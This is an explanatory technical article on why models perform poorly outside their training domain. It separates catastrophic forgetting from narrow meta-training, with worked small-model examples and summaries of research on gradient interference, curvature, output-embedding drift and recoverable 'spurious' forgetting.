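# Catastrophic forgetting and narrow meta-training: why performance drops outside the training domain

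## What forgetting, meta-training and task diversity mean

A machine-learning model often does well on the kind of data it was trained on and badly on everything else. Two causes of this gap look alike because both lead to poor scores outside the model's training domain. A domain is a source of data with its own kind of input, such as photographs, X-rays or legal text. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of an earlier ability caused by later training on something else. Narrow meta-training trains a model to learn from a few examples, but only on problems that resemble one another. The model loses no earlier ability, but its way of learning works only on those problems.

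Qwen2.5-Math is an example of forgetting after training on mathematics. Alibaba made it by training its general language model, Qwen2.5 7B, further on a large body of mathematical text. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave both models the same multiple-choice questions. On nineteen subjects in the humanities and social sciences, including world, US and European history, the share of correct answers, corrected for lucky guesses, fell from 74.2% to 49.5%. This was the largest drop among eight subject groups, though history has no separate score. Some of the drop may come from how the model answers rather than from lost knowledge, because its score on multiple-choice mathematics also fell, from 47.3% to 43.1%, and one would not expect it to have forgotten mathematics.

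In the X-ray case, the models had no earlier skill to lose, because their meta-training had included no X-rays. *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) tested whether image models meta-trained on ordinary photographs could learn new classes from a few labelled images of diseased crops, satellite views, skin lesions or chest X-rays. In a typical problem, a model might get five X-rays of each of several conditions and then have to sort new ones. X-rays were the least like photographs, since they lack perspective, natural scenes and colour. Accuracy tended to fall as the images became less like photographs, and in some cases the meta-trained models did worse than networks with random weights.

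### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A neural network is a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as θ. The loss L(θ) measures how wrong the outputs are on some set of examples, and training lowers it by repeated gradient steps. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the weights a little the opposite way:

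θ' = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Pretraining is the first long stage of training, on broad data. During it, a language model mostly learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, usually narrower, set of data. The mathematical training of Qwen2.5 falls between the two, because its subject is narrow but its corpus is closer in size to one used for pretraining. Ordinary fine-tuning can do similar damage. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025), fine-tuning all the weights of Meta's Llama3-8B on mathematics problems raised its mathematics score from 79.2% to 81.8%. But its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 65.9% to 44.1%, and its score on a programming test fell from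 59.1% to 18.9%.

This can happen because the gradient in the formula for the step depends only on the loss for the current data, not on what the same weights were doing for earlier data. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), adjusting the weights to suit a new task is likely to push them away from the values that suited the old one. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity.

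*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) compares training on mathematics alone with training on a mixture of mathematics and an earlier task, language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model is Flan-T5-Base, a small language model with 250 million weights. Within 1,000 steps of training on mathematics alone, its accuracy on inference fell from 81.0% to 16.5%. That is worse than guessing among the usual three answers, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, whatever else it had lost. When the training data were half mathematics and half inference, the model reached 86.2% on inference and 12.0% on mathematics, the same mathematics score as the model trained on mathematics alone. Mixing earlier or general data into later training to preserve earlier abilities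 is called replay. When later training improves an earlier ability, the effect is called backward transfer.

### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

Researchers knew in the 1980s that new learning would disturb old learning in a network, but they thought the disturbance might be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks.

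Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise in 1989 with an experiment on single-digit addition, which French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned the seventeen sums with a one in them (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right. Then it learned the seventeen sums with a two, with no further practice on the ones. Within one to five rounds on the twos, accuracy on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. At the start of the second stage, accuracy fell even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which belonged to both sets.

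McCloskey and Cohen called forgetting in neural networks "catastrophic" in comparison with forgetting in people. In a 1959 study, volunteers learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that reused the same cues, and gradually forgot the first. A network given a similar exercise forgot its first list almost at once.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. He also found that the networks did not steadily improve at telling studied items from new ones as learning went on, and sometimes got worse. French attributes the problem to the single set of weights shared by all the items, which also lets a network generalise from one item to another.

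### Learning from a few examples

A task here is one learning problem, such as telling five bird species apart. Meta-training is training over many small tasks so that the model learns to solve a new task from a few examples. Meta-training is usually divided into episodes, and *Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes how they are built. Each episode has N classes and a few labelled examples of each, k per class in the simplest case. The model learns from these examples, called the support set, and is then tested on other examples of the same classes, called the query set. A "5-way, 5-shot" episode has five classes with five labelled images each, so its support set contains 25 images.

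Each label applies only within its episode. A species that is class 2 in one episode may be class 4 in another and missing from a third, so memorising which label goes with which bird doesn't help. The model lowers its loss over thousands of episodes by learning to turn any support set into a good classifier. The test episodes use classes that did not appear in training.

Prototypical networks do this by distance. A network g converts each image x into a list of numbers g(x), its embedding, which can be read as a point in space. The prototype c_k of class k is the average of the embeddings of that class's support examples, and the probability that a query image belongs to class k depends on how close it lies to each prototype:

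p(class k) = exp(−‖g(x) − c_k‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖g(x) − c_j‖²)

With two classes at squared distances of 1 and 4, the nearer one gets a probability of about 95%. During meta-training, gradient steps based on the query-set errors adjust the weights of g so that it places images of the same class close together and away from other classes. After meta-training the weights are fixed and a new task requires only new averages, so performance on it depends on g. If g has learned to detect colour and outline in photographs, and two kinds of X-ray differ in neither, their prototypes will be nearly identical.

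MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, leaves the weights free to change on each new task and meta-trains the point from which they start. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, set the procedure out as two nested loops. In the inner loop the model takes a gradient step on the support set:

θ' = θ − η∇L_support(θ)

The outer loop measures the query loss at the new weights, L_query(θ'), and adjusts the starting weights θ to make that loss smaller on average over many tasks. MAML therefore optimizes θ for performance after the inner step, and the model may be useless before it. Calculating how the query loss depends on θ requires differentiating through the inner step, which takes a lot of compute and memory. Triantafillou and colleagues often ran out of memory when they tried this, so they used a common approximation that ignores the gradients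 of the inner steps.

A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the procedure. Each task is to match some number a, with the loss (θ − a)² on both support and query data. If η = 0.25, one step moves θ exactly halfway to a. If the training tasks are a = 1 and a = 3, equally often, the best starting point is θ = 2, because one step leads to 1.5 or 2.5 and the query loss is 0.25 either way. On a new task with a = 11, the step goes from 2 to 6.5 and the loss is 20.25. The model's procedure can be called a specialised solution, because it works on the training tasks and fails outside them. The model has not forgotten anything, since at no stage of training could it have solved a = 11 in one step. Training tasks spread evenly from 1 to 21 would have moved the starting point to 11 and solved the new task completely, but the query loss on a = 1 would have risen from 0.25 to 25. A network with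 millions of weights has more ways to avoid this trade-off.

In-context learning is a third way to learn from a few examples. The examples go into the model's input before the question, and the weights do not change. Large language models acquire some ability to do this from pretraining on text that isn't arranged into episodes, and meta-training on sequences of examples can strengthen it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two ways of giving a small Llama model new information, using questions about short passages. The model answered 87.7% correctly with the passage in the prompt, but 47.3% when it had to absorb the passage through a gradient step instead. MAML-style meta-training of all its weights raised the second figure to 58.6%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model with the passage in its prompt can copy the answer. Still, it shows that accuracy can depend heavily on how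 a model takes in the same passage.

### Many tasks and varied tasks

Meta-training draws its tasks from a task distribution, which is the set of possible tasks and their probabilities. Test tasks may come from the same distribution or a different one. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, point out that the usual image benchmarks already change the distribution between training and testing, because the test classes are never among the training classes. This is a milder change than moving to a new domain, since a new task with ten unfamiliar bird species still uses photographs of birds. Out-of-domain performance is performance on tasks from a domain absent from the training in question, such as X-rays after training on photographs. Single-domain meta-training means that all training tasks come from the same domain.

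"Task diversity" is a looser term, and writers use it for at least three quantities: the number of training tasks, their spread, and the number of domains they come from. A training set can be high on one of these and low on another. The benchmark miniImageNet, for example, has 64 training classes of photographs. Setlur and colleagues calculate that these yield about 910 million five-way tasks, counting each ordering of the same five classes as a separate task; ignoring order leaves about 7.6 million. Either way, all the tasks draw on the same 64 classes.

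The number of training tasks does seem to matter when the test tasks resemble them. Setlur and colleagues meta-trained prototypical networks to recognize shoes with a given pair of attributes from five positive and five negative examples, drawing training and test tasks from the same distribution. Accuracy was 77.7% with 50 training tasks and 86.6% with 1,000. But the larger run also had twenty times as many support and query sets, so the improvement could have come from either the extra tasks or the extra images.

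Spread is how much the tasks differ from one another. For example, telling dogs from chairs requires different features than telling dog breeds apart, even though both tasks use photographs.

The number of domains in a dataset depends on how one defines a domain. *Meta-Dataset* combines ten image collections, including birds, fungi, traffic signs, handwritten characters and quick line drawings. Guo and colleagues describe it as natural images from a single domain, though that description doesn't seem to fit the characters and drawings. A claim about whether diversity helps therefore means little unless one knows which quantity the experimenter varied.

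### Losing an ability and never acquiring it

A network can only forget an ability it once had. If a network starts from random weights and meta-trains only on photographs, it may fail completely on X-rays, but that failure isn't forgetting because the network never learned to handle X-rays. Harmon and colleagues make the same distinction for single questions. They count a question as forgetting if the model got it right before training and wrong afterwards, and as "non-acquisition" if the model got it wrong both times.

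A pretrained model can suffer from catastrophic forgetting and narrow meta-training at the same time. For example, an image model might see some medical scans in pretraining and then be meta-trained only on bird photographs. If it does badly on X-rays, the bird training may have overwritten features that used to respond to scans. The model may also have learned a way of adapting to new tasks that works only for birds. We can't tell from the poor score alone whether one or both of these happened.

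Two comparisons can separate forgetting from the effect of task diversity. The first tests the same model on the same X-ray tasks before and after meta-training, and a drop in its score is forgetting. The second meta-trains two copies of the model on the same amount of data, one on birds and the other on a broad range of domains, and tests both on X-rays, which neither training set contains. In an invented example, the pretrained model scores 60% on the X-ray tasks, the bird-trained copy 45% and the broadly trained copy 70%. The bird-trained copy is 25 points behind the broadly trained one, but only the 15 points it lost from the original 60% are forgetting. The other 10 are a gain that only the broad training produced.

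Without the first comparison, the second would show a 25-point gap but not its cause. Broad training data can also act as replay, keeping old features in use, so a broadly trained copy may score higher only because it forgot less. A network that starts from random weights has no earlier training to forget, so comparing narrow with broad training is enough.

The amounts of data have to match because a broad training set is usually also bigger. If the broad copy trains on 100,000 images from ten domains and the narrow copy on 10,000 from one, the extra images might explain the whole difference. But if the total is held fixed, each of the ten domains gets a tenth of the data, and the broad copy may well do worse on birds.

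## How training on one domain overwrites what was learned on others

How much a model forgets about domain A while training on domain B depends on how the gradients of the two domains align. Once the model has learned A well, forgetting also depends on how steeply A's loss rises as the weights move away from the values they reached.

### One step on B, measured on A

A gradient step on B changes the weights by −η∇L_B. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by roughly its own slope times that movement:

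change in L_A ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, a small step on B also lowers the loss on A, which Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call transfer in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. If it is negative, the step on B raises the loss on A, which they call interference. Interference is symmetric, so a small step on A would also raise the loss on B. Both effects need shared weights, because two examples that use entirely separate weights have a dot product of zero.

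For each weight in several large language models, *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) multiplies the gradient on knowledge the model had already mastered by the gradient on new material. The product was negative for 50% to 75% of the weights and positive for the rest. The negative products generally outweighed the positive ones, so the sum was negative. Learning the new material therefore moved some weights in ways that helped the old knowledge, but the net effect was forgetting.

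The dot product cannot explain all forgetting, though. Once a model has fully learned A, it sits at a minimum of A's loss, where the gradient ∇L_A is close to zero. The dot product is then close to zero as well, whatever B's gradient looks like. But a minimum is the bottom of a valley, and moving far enough in most directions leads uphill. For a total weight change Δθ, the damage is about

½ Δθᵀ H_A Δθ

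where H_A is the Hessian of A's loss, the table of its second derivatives, which describes how the valley curves in each direction. The formula comes from a standard approximation that treats the valley as a parabola. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used it to analyse forgetting, and they note that it can be arbitrarily bad for large movements in a general non-linear function. Their defence is that large networks tend to have well-behaved losses near their minima.

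### Two weights, two tasks

A model with two weights illustrates both formulas. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A requires the output 1 for the input (1, 1). Both weights start at zero and get the same gradient, so they rise equally to w = (0.5, 0.5), which solves the task.

Task B requires the output 2 for the input (1, 0). Since the second input is zero, w₂ gets no gradient, and training on B alone moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (2, 0.5). This solves B but raises the output for A's input from 1 to 2.5, so A's loss is now ½(1.5)² = 1.125.

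The quadratic formula, ½ΔwᵀH_AΔw, gives exactly the same number because A's loss, ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², is itself quadratic. All four entries of H_A are 1 and the weight change is Δw = (1.5, 0), so the formula gives ½(1.5)² = 1.125.

Training on B can damage A even when A's gradient is zero at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step on B moves w₁ from 0.5 to 0.65 and raises A's loss to only 0.011. After that step, A's gradient is (0.15, 0.15) and B's is (−1.35, 0). Their dot product is about −0.20, so the two tasks now interfere, and the second step adds 0.029 to A's loss, more than twice what the first step added.

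The model has enough capacity for both tasks. The weights (2, −1) give 1 for A's input and 2 for B's, and training on both tasks together would reach them, but training on B alone cannot because it never changes w₂. Alternating between the tasks reduces the forgetting. After another round on A and another on B, the weights are (2, −0.25) and A's loss is 0.28, a quarter of what it was.

Training on an input at right angles to A's doesn't change the model's output for A. Suppose that after learning A, the model trains on a task that requires an output of 2 for the input (1, −1). The gradient is a multiple of the input, so the two weights move by equal and opposite amounts, from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, −0.5). The model now outputs 2 for (1, −1) and still outputs 1 for A's input, (1, 1).

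### When similar tasks interfere

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out the theory for linear models with any number of weights. The model trains on each task until it fits perfectly, and some single setting of the weights solves all the tasks. For two tasks whose inputs differ by an angle α, the worst-case forgetting after one pass is proportional to

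cos²α (1 − cos²α)

Forgetting is zero when the angle between the two tasks' inputs is 0 or 90 degrees, and largest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0). At 90 degrees, updates from the second task do not affect outputs on the first. At 0 degrees, the inputs point the same way, and since one setting of the weights solves both tasks, learning the first also solves the second.

If two tasks require different answers to the same input, no setting of the weights satisfies both, so learning one must damage performance on the other. For example, a chatbot trained to answer medical questions cautiously and then trained to answer them bluntly has this conflict, unless the input indicates which style to use.

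A model can forget much more over a long sequence of tasks than over two. Evron and colleagues constructed a sequence in which the model sees each task once and by the end has lost almost everything it learned earlier, even though one setting of the weights would solve every task. If the model instead cycles through a fixed set of tasks, forgetting shrinks towards zero.

A similar rule applies to each layer of a deep network. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) explains that if x is a layer's input for an old example, changing the layer's weight matrix W by ΔW does not affect its output for that example when ΔW x = 0. If this holds in every layer for every old example, the network's outputs on those examples stay the same.

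This is hard to guarantee for a pretrained language model because the developer fine-tuning it usually doesn't have the pretraining data. Cosentino (2026) proves in *PLATE* that approximate protection can still allow forgetting. If some permitted update shifts the old outputs even slightly, some permitted update also raises the old loss, by an amount that grows with the square of that shift. This is a worst case, and ordinary training may not produce the harmful update.

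### Curvature in real networks

H_A has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody writes it out in full for a large network. Mirzadeh and colleagues use a simpler upper bound:

forgetting ≤ ½ λ ‖Δθ‖²

Here λ is the curvature in the steepest direction and ‖Δθ‖ is the distance the weights have moved. In the two-weight example, λ is 2, so the bound is 2.25. This is twice the real damage because the weights did not move in the steepest direction. With millions of weights, the bound is likely to be much looser.

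It still suggests that a model should forget less if it learns A in a wide, flat valley. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. To get flatter valleys, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and adjusted the learning rate and batch size. The forgetting score was 1.61 with these settings on both tasks and 19.37 without them on either. It was 4.77 when they used the settings only for the first task and 12.45 when they used them only for the second. So the shape of the old task's valley mattered more, but how the network learned the new task also mattered.

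Language models show some evidence of the same pattern. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) measured curvature after fine-tuning on a first task, then measured how much of that task the model forgot after fine-tuning on a second. The safety dataset SaferDialogues had lower curvature than other safety tasks, and models forgot it less. The curvature estimate used only 50 training examples, so it is rough.

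Forgetting depends on the new task as well as on the curvature of the old task's loss. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) kept the old task the same and found that forgetting varied significantly with the choice of new task. The size of the first gradient on the new task correlated strongly with later forgetting. This fits the full quadratic formula, in which the old task determines H_A and the new task determines Δθ.

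Freezing the components that two tasks share can also reduce forgetting, as the theory predicts. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) identified the components that both tasks relied on, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one task. Performance on the other task was 2.05% to 84.34% better than after ordinary fine-tuning, across every combination of model and task pair. Some of this gain may come from freezing weights at all, whichever ones they are, since a model with fewer trainable weights usually changes less.

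### Why the damage is concentrated

The quadratic formula gives the size of the damage but not which outputs go wrong. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give a formula for the change in the model's outputs on A, which one can calculate before any training on B. Without an optional penalty term, it is

Δf_A = −K_AB K_BB⁻¹ r_B

The term r_B lists the model's errors on B before it trains on B. K_BB measures how strongly a step on one B example changes the output for another, and K_AB measures how strongly a step on a B example changes the output for an A example. In the two-weight model these are dot products of the inputs, so K_AB and K_BB are both 1. The error on B is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and the formula correctly predicts that A's output will rise by 1.5. For the input (1, −1), K_AB is zero, so the formula predicts no change.

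For squared-error loss, the formula is exact if only a linear output layer is trained, and approximate otherwise. In small networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99.

Hidekel and Raviv then split the change in outputs into separate patterns, each a combination of outputs that can shift together. Between one and six patterns accounted for 50% to 90% of the sum of the squared changes, which is what "low-rank" means in their title. In one experiment on digits, one of the 500 possible patterns accounted for 78%.

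This concentration comes mostly from the particular errors that B's data correct. Neural networks change more easily in some ways than others, so Hidekel and Raviv tested whether any training at all would produce concentrated changes. They replaced the model's real errors on B in the formula with random errors of the same total size. It then took 217 patterns to account for 90% of the change, compared with 4 for the real forgetting.

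When a network had learned the digits 0 to 4 and then trained on 5 to 9, it labelled every test image of an old digit as one of the new ones. A general rise in the scores for new digits would be enough to cause these errors, but the network had also become bad at telling the old digits apart. When Hidekel and Raviv allowed only the five old answers, accuracy was 29.8%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

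How far this carries over to large models is uncertain. The overall strength of K_AB before training predicted how much a small network would forget on digits, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For a convolutional network on photographs, the correlation was only 0.36. Hidekel and Raviv say that their formula captures only part of what happens in full fine-tuning, where the network's internal features change during training. Language models also use a different loss, which breaks another of the formula's assumptions.

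### How a new output layer distorts good features

Fine-tuning an image model for a new set of classes usually begins with a new output layer, often called the head. The pretrained lower layers turn an image into features, such as shapes and textures, and the head turns those features into an answer. The new head starts with random weights, so it gets most answers wrong at first. These errors produce large gradients that change the lower layers, even though their features may have needed little correction.

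Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning can make a model worse on unfamiliar images. The gradient changes the features only in directions that the training inputs cover. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

A model with three weights is enough to show this overwriting. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ define the feature and v is the head. Suppose the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the perfect feature, b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head is still untrained and starts at v = 0. Training then uses a single input, (1, 0), whose correct answer is 1.

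If only the head trains, it reaches v = 1 and the model is right for every input. If all three weights train in very small steps, v and b₁ rise together and stop at about 0.79 and 1.27, where their product is 1. The second feature weight, b₂, gets no gradient and stays at 1, so the model outputs 0.79 for the input (0, 1) instead of the correct 1. The error comes from v, which is too small for the unchanged b₂.

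The theorem that Kumar and colleagues prove covers a larger version of this case:

- The model is a linear feature layer followed by a linear head, trained on squared error in infinitely small steps.
- The training inputs cover only some of the possible directions, and the test inputs include others.
- The pretrained features are close to the ideal ones, and the head starts at random or at zero.

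Under mild conditions on the angles between the features and the training data, the theorem gives a lower bound on a fully fine-tuned model's error on the test inputs. This bound grows with the mismatch between the starting head and the ideal one, and it holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. If the pretrained features are perfect, training only the head gives zero error on these inputs, while fine-tuning the whole model always leaves some error.

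The remedy is to train the head alone first, with the features frozen, and then fine-tune the whole model. By the second stage the head is roughly right, so the errors are small and the features change less. In the three-weight model, the head would already be at 1, so the error would be zero and no weights would change.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten tests in which the images differed from the training images but the classes stayed the same. In one, the model trained on sketches and had to recognise photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. In another, it trained on satellite images of North America and had to classify images of Africa and Europe. They also measured accuracy on new images of the same kind as the training data.

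| Method | Accuracy on familiar kinds of image | Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the head, then fine-tune everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning the whole model did worse than training only the head on eight of the ten tests. The two exceptions used test images collected to resemble the training images closely. The largest difference was for models trained on sketches, where fine-tuning scored 55.5% on unfamiliar images and training only the head scored 79.7%. This case illustrates the theory poorly, because fine-tuning also did worse on new sketches (84.5% against 89.4%). Without it, the average gap on unfamiliar images shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

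Other checks gave the theory mixed support. Using the unfamiliar test images to choose when to stop training raised fine-tuning's score to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% for training only the head with the same advantage. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning changed the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones, as predicted, but only slightly, with distances of 0.0188 and 0.0167. The linear theory predicts no change in directions outside the training data. The evidence is stronger for the remedy of training the head first, which cut both distances to about 0.001.

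The advantage of freezing the pretrained features also depends on their quality. With a weaker pretrained model and the same animal photographs, fine-tuning the whole model scored 71% on the unfamiliar images, while training only the head scored 66%.

### Words that the new data never use

Fine-tuning a language model usually keeps the pretrained output layer, so there is no random head to cause distortion. But Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that this layer can still account for much of the forgetting, because of how training treats tokens (words or pieces of words) that do not appear in the new data.

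The output layer stores a list of numbers w_t for each token t, its output embedding. To predict the next token, the model compares its summary of the text so far, h, with every output embedding, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For a token that is not the correct answer, the gradient is

p_t h

where p_t is the probability that the model gave it. A gradient step therefore pushes that token's score down. If the model is learning Korean, an English word that never occurs in the Korean text gets a small push down at every position and never a push up.

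These pushes should hardly matter, because p_t is usually tiny. But language models generally train with an optimiser called Adam, which rescales the step for each weight:

step = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient always has the same sign, m and √v are about the same size, so the step is close to η however small the gradient is. A steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ gives a step of 0.83η. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces that step to 0.0005η.

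Input embeddings, which represent the tokens the model reads, don't have this problem because each one gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text. In five models that keep separate input and output embeddings, between 35% and 51% of the input-embedding weights received no gradient during training, while every output-embedding weight received some.

To find out where forgetting happened, Han and colleagues trained six models of up to 1.4 billion weights on 40 million tokens of Korean, without replay. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code. Then they repeated the training many times, freezing one group of weights in each run. They grouped the weights by location and by the typical size of their gradients, √v.

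In five of the models, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing input-embedding weights with equally small gradients made almost no difference. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network, between the two sets of embeddings, removed only 0.4% to 12.3% of the forgetting, so the number of frozen weights alone does not explain the benefit. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, forgot so much at its usual learning rate that freezing did not help, but it showed the same pattern at a lower learning rate.

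Much of the forgetting also happens outside the output embeddings. Freezing the weights with the largest gradients in the body of the network removed 26% to 57% of the forgetting, and in three of the five models it removed more than freezing the output embeddings did. But freezing these weights usually made the model worse at learning Korean, by as much as 41%. The output embeddings, by contrast, account for a large share of the forgetting and little of the new learning.

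Han and colleagues then made all the weights trainable and raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only. They tested this on eight models from four families, with up to 12 billion weights. The table shows the seven that trained stably. Loss is in nats, and a rise of 0.664 nats roughly halves the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, on a geometric average.

| Model | Rise in loss, usual ε | Rise in loss, raised ε | Forgetting removed |
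|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

All seven learned Korean at least as well as with the usual setting. The result for Pythia-410M is the least reliable and comes from three training runs. Over six runs, the average fell to 32.7%, and the model learned 7% less Korean. In some runs, the change recovered little and the model also learned less.

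Freezing the output embeddings of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data reduced forgetting about as much as raising ε did, and so did updating an output embedding only when its token appears in the current batch. All three methods stop the same embeddings from drifting, which suggests that this drift, rather than some other effect of ε, causes the forgetting.

In three models trained on Korean, the embeddings of absent tokens also drifted mostly in one shared direction. That direction accounted for 66% to 81% of their movement, compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens. This resembles the concentrated damage that Hidekel and Raviv describe, although they studied changes in outputs rather than weights. Han and colleagues leave open whether one kind of change implies the other.

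The effect depends on how much of the old vocabulary is missing from the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on English instructions, raising ε removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, compared with 30% to 43% for Korean instructions. Freezing the feed-forward layers removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting with English instructions, but also reduced learning somewhat. So absent tokens probably explain less of the forgetting when a model specialises in English mathematics or law, where many ordinary words still appear.

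Most of these results measure loss rather than ability. In one check on Pythia-6.9B, ordinary training on mathematics lowered the model's average score across five benchmarks by 3.21 points, while training with a raised ε lowered it by 0.52. That check used a smaller increase in ε and some replay, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those for Korean. The explanation also applies only to optimisers that rescale each weight separately, as Adam does, so it does not cover Muon, a newer optimiser.

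ε has to be raised during training. When Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift afterwards by editing the output embeddings, they reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Other kinds of damage may be easier to repair. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) filtered the weight changes of fine-tuned models after training and recovered about 81% of the lost benchmark performance. However, their models had trained on English tasks, where fewer of the old tokens would have been missing.

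## Whether forgotten abilities are erased or only harder to reach

A test score may fall because later training overwrote the weights that held the ability. The weights may also still hold the ability, but the model now treats old questions as if they belonged to the new task.

Some results could mean either that an ability was erased or that it became harder to reach. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on nutrition cut its score for acknowledging non-food queries from 99.6% to 10.7%. The paper describes this as catastrophic forgetting of the ability to follow instructions. But the model may still be able to tell food from other subjects and have learned to give nutrition answers to everything.

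Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the two explanations with a formula. For a finite set of tasks t, the probability that a model gives answer y to input x is

P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) P(y | t, x)

Here P(t | x) is the probability that the model treats the input x as task t, and P(y | t, x) is the probability that it then gives the answer y. Overwriting damages P(y | t, x), while mistaking the task damages P(t | x).

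Suppose a model answers 90% of an old task's questions correctly when it recognises the task, and none when it doesn't. If fine-tuning leaves it recognising the task in only 30% of the questions, its score falls from 90% to 27%. A model that always recognised the task but had lost most of its skill at it could get the same score.

### Prompts that bring an ability back

Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning biases a model towards its newest abilities without removing the older ones. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* that the support for this "task inference" hypothesis came from synthetic data and small transformers. They looked for the same effect in larger models trained on a series of ordinary language tasks. One model, which had last learned to sort Yahoo questions by topic, answered "Health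 and Wellness" when asked whether one sentence followed from another.

Sun and colleagues' models write a short rationale before answering, so the researchers supplied the start of a correct one. They found that the first 20% of a rationale revealed nothing about the answer, yet it partly restored the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Full recovery on two inference tests required up to 40% of the rationale for the largest model and 80% for the smallest. Excerpts that long may have provided some of the reasoning the models were meant to do themselves.

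They also searched for meaningless strings to add to the prompt. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. With the strings added and the weights unchanged, the models answered more than 90% of these questions correctly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the search chose a separate string for each question, and in one version it aimed directly at the correct answer. Such a search might get correct answers even from a model that never learned the task, especially when there are only two or three possible answers. The versions that aimed only at the first 20% of a rationale are more convincing because the model had to finish the reasoning itself.

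### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model keeps its knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. To tell lost knowledge from lost task alignment, they had to know exactly which facts a model had been trained on, so they invented 200,000 people with birthdays, universities and employers. They trained a model from random weights on statements about 100,000 of these people and on answering questions about them, then on answering questions about 20,000 new people.

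Within 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining half did not contain the answers to the test half, so retraining could restore the model's way of answering but not the facts it was tested on. Accuracy on the test half returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the final model. Almost all the facts had therefore survived, though the final model's slightly lower accuracy may reflect a real loss.

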